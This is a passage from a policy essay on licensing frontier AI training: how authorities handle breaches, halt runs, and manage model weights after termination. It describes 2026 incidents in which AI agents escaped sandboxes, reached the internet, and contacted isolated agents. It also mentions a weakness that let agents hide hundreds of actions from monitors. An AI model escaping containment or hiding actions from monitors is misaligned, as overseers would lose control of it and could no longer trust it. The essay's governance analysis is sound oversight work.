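One comment in the 1993 debate was that the draft did not provide for withdrawing an authorization. The Commission added a provision for this in 1998. Under the final Article 6(3), if an operator fails to conform to the terms of its authorization, the state "shall take such actions as appropriate, including where necessary terminating the authorization".

The state has a duty to act but can choose how. For the specimen license, an authority might respond to breaches like this:

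- If the developer sends its monthly account of chip-hours late, the authority orders it to correct the failure and fines it if it does not.
- If the developer adds a training environment without consent, it must stop the run and return to the last checkpoint from before the change.
- If a training environment has a route to the internet, the authority suspends reinforcement learning until independent testers have confirmed the repair.
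- If the developer hides an escape or trains a secret copy, the authority ends the license.

The International Law Commission made its commentary on termination firmer shortly before it finished its work. A June 2001 draft said the state "may" terminate the authorization, but the final commentary says it "shall" do so "as appropriate". The state can still judge whether termination is appropriate, but it must end the license once it concludes that nothing less will control the risk.

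The final commentary also distinguishes ending an authorization from prohibiting the activity altogether. A developer might lose its license because of poor security and apply again after improving its security. Prohibition would suit a training run that is too dangerous under any conditions the developer could meet. Only prohibition can be used against a developer that never had a license.

A state is not automatically in breach when an operator violates a condition of its authorization. In the 1993 debate on a neighboring article, one speaker argued that a state with suitable rules should not be responsible merely because a private operator disobeyed them. Article 6(3) concerns how the state responds to the violation. If the hourly records showed that a training environment had reached the internet, and the authority did nothing for a month, the state could hardly claim to have exercised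 due diligence.

According to the June 2001 draft commentary, a failure of prevention does not make the hazardous activity itself unlawful, but the state of origin may be responsible for the failure. A threatened country could then demand that the state enforce its license. After the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion, the threatened country would have a good argument that it need not wait for the model to cause damage.

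### What stopping a run involves

Stopping pre-training is technically easy. The software saves a checkpoint, and the chips stop computing. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, even a sudden stop wastes at most 20,000 chip-hours in the standing example, or about $40,000.

Large training runs already stop often because chips and network equipment fail. While training a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Its engineers restarted the run from saved checkpoints.

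To resume training properly, the developer needs both the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to help determine how far to adjust each weight. With a common method, saving these averages would increase the standing example's checkpoint from one terabyte to about seven. The developer also has to record its place in the data and the current settings. It can then continue almost as if training had never stopped, so an order to stop needn't destroy the work already done.

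Reinforcement learning is harder to stop safely. Thousands of agents may be in the middle of tasks, so the developer has to shut down their programs and cut their connections as well as stop adjusting the weights. Stopping the run doesn't remove anything an agent has already left on another company's computer. An automatic stop can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's September escape, when staff had to end the run by hand.

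The main cost of a halt is the idle hardware. At $960,000 a day, a two-week halt costs the standing developer about $13.4 million, or 16 percent of the price of pre-training. The developer could recover some of this if it had other work for the chips.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026, and in each case the company made the decision itself.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the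 White House it would delay the release of Astra, and that an official described the delay as voluntary.

Oddly, this pause covered models that OpenAI meant to deploy, although the main model in the July intrusion was one it did not plan to release. OpenAI may have restricted its research models in other ways, but a regulator would probably have started with the type of model that had caused the trouble.

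OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning runs for longer. *Path to Astra*, the company's account of the model's development, describes stricter safety and security requirements for the environment those runs would use. The company restarted the large run on August 28. Twenty-three days later, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past its network restrictions. The August work may have prevented other escapes, but OpenAI's own judgment that training was safe enough to resume was not reliable.

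The September pause was broader, covering training, testing and internal use with tools for OpenAI's most capable models but not its less capable ones. It has ended, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. OpenAI disclosed this on October 23, about three weeks after the restart.

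Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The company repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. A developer's containment can therefore fail because of third-party software.

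OpenAI's statement in The Tribune said the tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The specimen license forbids any route, so an authority applying it would have needed stronger evidence before letting the training resume.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings on October 22. A licensing authority could have required that verification before allowing a restart.

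Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. This pause was narrower than a halt to all training on a model. It suits a license that lists the permitted environments, because the authority can suspend the higher-risk ones and let the rest continue. The authority would need to write that list itself, though, since the developer has a financial reason to classify its most useful environments as low risk.

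These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop reinforcement learning for weeks and survive. OpenAI said the August changes came at "great cost", but it still began releasing Astra in early September. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including the pause itself. There is less evidence about halting pre-training, or about waiting six months for other governments.

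The pauses are weak evidence that companies will stop whenever they should. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reports. A company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. Licensing reduces this problem by imposing the same conditions on every developer in the country, but it does not bind competitors abroad.

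### What is left after the license ends

Ending a license takes away the developer's permission to train, but the developer still has the weights. If the authority stopped the training run in the standing example halfway, the developer would have a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the licensing threshold suggested earlier.

Such a model would be weaker than a finished one, but perhaps not for long. Toward the end of pre-training, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which improves the model considerably. Someone with the halfway checkpoint could run this last phase early, perhaps with a tenth to a fifth of the compute already used to train it. The developer could also send the checkpoint to a country without a licensing law and finish the run there.

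Deleting the weights would be the safest outcome if the authority could confirm it. An inspector can watch the developer erase every declared copy, but no record can prove that an employee did not keep another. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators may need to understand what went wrong, so the authority might prefer to have one encrypted copy stored offline, with the key split between the developer and the authority.

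In the specimen license, the duties to encrypt checkpoints and limit outgoing data are conditions of permission to train. If the license were written so that these duties ended with that permission, the developer would have fewer security duties just after the authority had decided that it couldn't be trusted. American nuclear law avoids a similar gap. When a plant closes permanently, its license continues to authorize possession of the plant and binds the owner until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ends the license in writing.

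The specimen license could include these terms:

1. Before each reinforcement learning run, the developer must demonstrate that it can stop every agent and cut all outside connections within ten minutes.
2. After a suspension, training may resume only with the authority's written consent. Testers chosen by the authority must first check the repairs.
3. If the license expires or the authority ends it, the developer must stop training and using the model, and declare every copy of the weights within seven days.
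4. The developer may not transfer, publish or delete any copy without the authority's consent.
5. The security and inspection conditions remain in force until the authority confirms in writing that the developer no longer holds the weights.

The third term would be too harsh for a developer whose license had simply reached its 12-month limit. The developer could keep using the model if it applied for renewal in time and the authority had found no serious breach. The authority would still have to decide on the renewal, because its silence is not consent.
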